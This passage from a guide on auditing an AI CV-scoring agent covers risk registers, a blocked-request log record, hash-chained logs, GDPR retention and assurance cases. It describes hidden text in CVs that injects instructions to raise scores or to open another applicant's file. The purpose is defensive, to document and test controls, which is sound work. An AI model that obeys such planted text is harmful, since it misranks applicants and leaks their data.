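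The 0.5% limit is half the assumed share of doctored CVs because the filter will miss some. Without such conditions, a decision would remain in the file after its assumptions had stopped being true. Moreau should not report to the sales department because its bonus may depend on the release date.

The warning in the instructions for use, WARN-4, tells recruiters what can happen and what to do about it:

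> Text that is hard to see can raise an applicant's score. In our tests, 4 of 300 doctored CVs reached the shortlist. Open the original CV of every shortlisted applicant before you approve an interview. A missing score does not prove that the applicant cheated.

The last sentence protects applicants whose CVs merely confuse the software, for example because a design template contains leftover white text.

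Five weeks after the release, the gateway blocks a request and writes this record:

```json
{
  "event": "EV-48213",
  "time": "2028-03-14T09:26:31Z",
  "version": "3.1.4",
  "job": "scoring",
  "applicant": "p-5e91",
  "tool": "read_file",
  "requested_file": "p-02c7",
  "result": "blocked",
  "control": "CTRL-22",
  "hazard": "HAZ-07",
  "fallback": "MODE-3",
  "content_ref": "enc-5e91-118",
  "previous_hash": "9c41...",
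  "hash": "e07b..."
}
```

The application goes to a recruiter without a score. Nobody's data has leaked, so this is not a serious incident, but the provider should examine it. Several such requests in one week could mean that applicants are sharing a template.

### From the risk to the log and back

An auditor who starts with RISK-07b can follow the identifiers to CTRL-22 and then TEST-113, and can search the logs for every request that CTRL-22 has blocked. Another auditor who wants to know whether the provider foresaw event EV-48213 can follow its record to HAZ-07, the test of the control and Moreau's decision.

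These links also let a script list every hazard without a control, every control without a test and every test of an outdated version. If the provider replaces the language model and releases version 3.2, TEST-112 still describes 3.1.4, so the script marks DEC-15 as expired until somebody repeats the test. In a folder of unconnected reports, a reader could easily mistake the old result for current evidence.

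A person has to read at least a sample of the links, because identifiers cannot show that a link makes sense. For example, the script would accept a link between HAZ-07 and a test of the login page.

### Chained hashes

The provider controls its own logs and would benefit from deleting an embarrassing record. Chaining hashes makes changes to the logs detectable. A hash function turns any data into a short string, called a hash. Even a tiny change to the data produces a different hash, and in practice nobody can find other data with the same one.

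Each log record contains the hash of the record before it. In symbols, hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ ‖ recordₙ), where H is the hash function and ‖ joins two pieces of data. If someone changes "blocked" to "allowed" in event EV-48213, or deletes the record, the hash stored in the next record no longer matches that of the record before it.

A person with full control of the log could alter a record and recalculate every later hash. The provider should therefore send the latest hash to someone outside its control each day, such as its customers or a timestamping service. If anyone then rewrites the earlier records, the log's hash will no longer match the copy held outside. Changes to records written since the last daily hash can still go unnoticed, so the provider of a system with more at stake might send a hash every few minutes.

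Chained logs make tampering detectable but don't prevent it, and they protect only what the software recorded. If the gateway never logged a request, or logged it wrongly, the chain will preserve the error. The provider can check for omissions by comparing the gateway's log with the database's own record of who opened which file.

The provider can use the same method to prove the order of events. If it adds the hash of its test plan to the chain before TEST-112 begins, it can later show that it chose the 4% limit before seeing the result.

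### Full logs and data protection

The most useful log for an investigator would contain the complete CV, the prompt, the model's answer and every tool call. But it would also be a second database of applicants' addresses, employment histories and sometimes health data, kept longer than the first. The GDPR requires organisations to limit personal data to what they need and to delete it when they no longer need it. Under Article 19 of the AI Act, data protection law can also change how long the provider keeps logs.

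Removing an applicant's record from the log breaks the chain of hashes, but the provider can avoid this by storing the content separately. In the example, the log holds only codes such as "p-5e91" and a reference to an encrypted copy of the CV and prompt. Each applicant's content has its own key, and the hash covers the encrypted version. When the provider deletes the key, nobody can read the content, but the hashes still match.

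The remaining codes are probably still personal data as long as someone can link them to a name, so they also need a deletion date. Hashing a name or a health status would not make it anonymous either. If a field can only be "disabled" or "not disabled", anyone can hash both values and see which one matches the stored hash.

Deleting the readable content after six months protects applicants from leaks, but it can deprive a rejected applicant of evidence of discrimination. A reasonable compromise would be to keep scores and the reasons for them until the deadline for legal claims has passed, and to delete full prompts sooner unless an incident or complaint requires them. The employer usually has to decide, because it is generally responsible for the applicants' data under the GDPR.

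### Evidence that a control works

Much of what companies keep for auditors proves only that a process took place. A certificate under EN 18286 would show that the provider has procedures for its development work, but it would not show whether hidden text in a CV can raise an applicant's rank.

| Control | Evidence of a process | Evidence that the control works |
|---|---|---|
| Text filter | A ticket stating that engineers installed it | The share of doctored CVs that still reach the shortlist |
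| One file per scoring job | A signed list of permissions | Refusals of forbidden requests on the version in use |
| Recruiter's review | A record that the recruiter clicked "approve" | The share of planted unqualified applicants that recruiters remove |
| Fallback to recruiters | A written procedure | Waiting times on a day when the provider switched the agent off |

Evidence of the process is still useful because an auditor needs it to tell who accepted the risk, which version the testers attacked and whether the limit was set before the result. But it cannot replace the evidence in the right-hand column, and it takes less work to produce, so a long file may contain little else.

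### What audits and disclosures have achieved

New York City has the longest experience with mandatory audits of hiring software. Since 2023, employers there that use certain automated hiring tools have had to have an independent bias audit no more than a year old and publish a summary of it. In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about such tools.

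The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because it covers only tools that play a large enough part in the decision, and employers judge that for themselves. An outsider who finds no report cannot tell whether the employer uses no such tool, considers its tool exempt or has ignored the rule. The AI Act's exemption for narrow procedural tasks has a similar weakness, although providers that rely on the exemption must register the system.

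Checks by the authorities can also miss a lot. The New York State Comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city department enforcing the law had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. A provider should therefore not take an uneventful inspection as evidence that its controls work. The bias audits compare how often a tool selects people from different groups, so a good result would not show how the tool handles hidden text in CVs.

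Developers of agents publish even less about safety. Of the 67 agents in the first edition of *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), about 19% had a published safety policy and fewer than 10% had results from outside safety evaluations. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covered 30 prominent agents and found no published internal safety results for 25 and no information on third-party testing for 23. The two editions selected their agents differently, so the figures do not show a trend.

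Some of these developers have probably run tests that they did not publish, but a provider that builds on their products cannot put unpublished tests in its file. Article 25(4) requires a written agreement between the provider and the model supplier. The provider should use it to obtain the supplier's test results, advance notice of model changes and permission to run its own attacks. If the supplier refuses, the provider has to test more itself or choose another supplier.

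### What an assurance case adds

The register lists what the provider did about HAZ-07 but doesn't explain why that is enough. That explanation belongs in an assurance case, a structured argument that divides a claim into smaller claims and supports each with evidence. Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and defence have used such arguments for decades, usually calling them "safety cases".

For RISK-07b, the main claim might be that hidden text in a CV cannot expose another applicant's data. It depends on three smaller claims:

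- The agent cannot open another applicant's file while it reads the CV. TEST-113 supports this.
- Nothing else in the scoring job contains other applicants' data. CTRL-23 is meant to ensure this, because each CV has its own prompt.
- The version that customers use has the same permissions as the version that the engineers tested.

Writing the argument out this way reveals two gaps. The register lists no test of CTRL-23 for RISK-07b, so nobody has checked whether data from one prompt can turn up in the next. No test compares the permissions at each customer with those on the test system either. Every row of the register was complete, so a reader could have approved it without noticing either gap. The provider should add both tests before Moreau signs.

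The main objection to safety cases is that people often write them after deciding to release the product, and then look only for evidence in its favour. The best-known example is the safety case for the Nimrod XV230, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The safety case had been finished the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that it was full of errors and had missed the dangers that destroyed the aircraft. The people who wrote it had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, so the work became a paperwork exercise.

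Leveson, who developed the hazard analysis method STPA, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that analysts should try to show that a system is unsafe, because people who set out to show that it is safe tend to overlook evidence that it is not. Haddon-Cave proposed keeping safety cases, but making them short and calling them "risk cases".

The criticism is convincing, but it also applies to the rest of the file. A company that has already promised its customers a release date can also choose weak adversarial tests or a generous limit. An assurance case at least sets out the reasoning so that someone can challenge it. The CV agent's provider could give that job to an engineer outside the project, who would look for conditions under which each claim fails and record every attempt in the file. Moreau would read those objections before the argument, while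 she can still delay the release.
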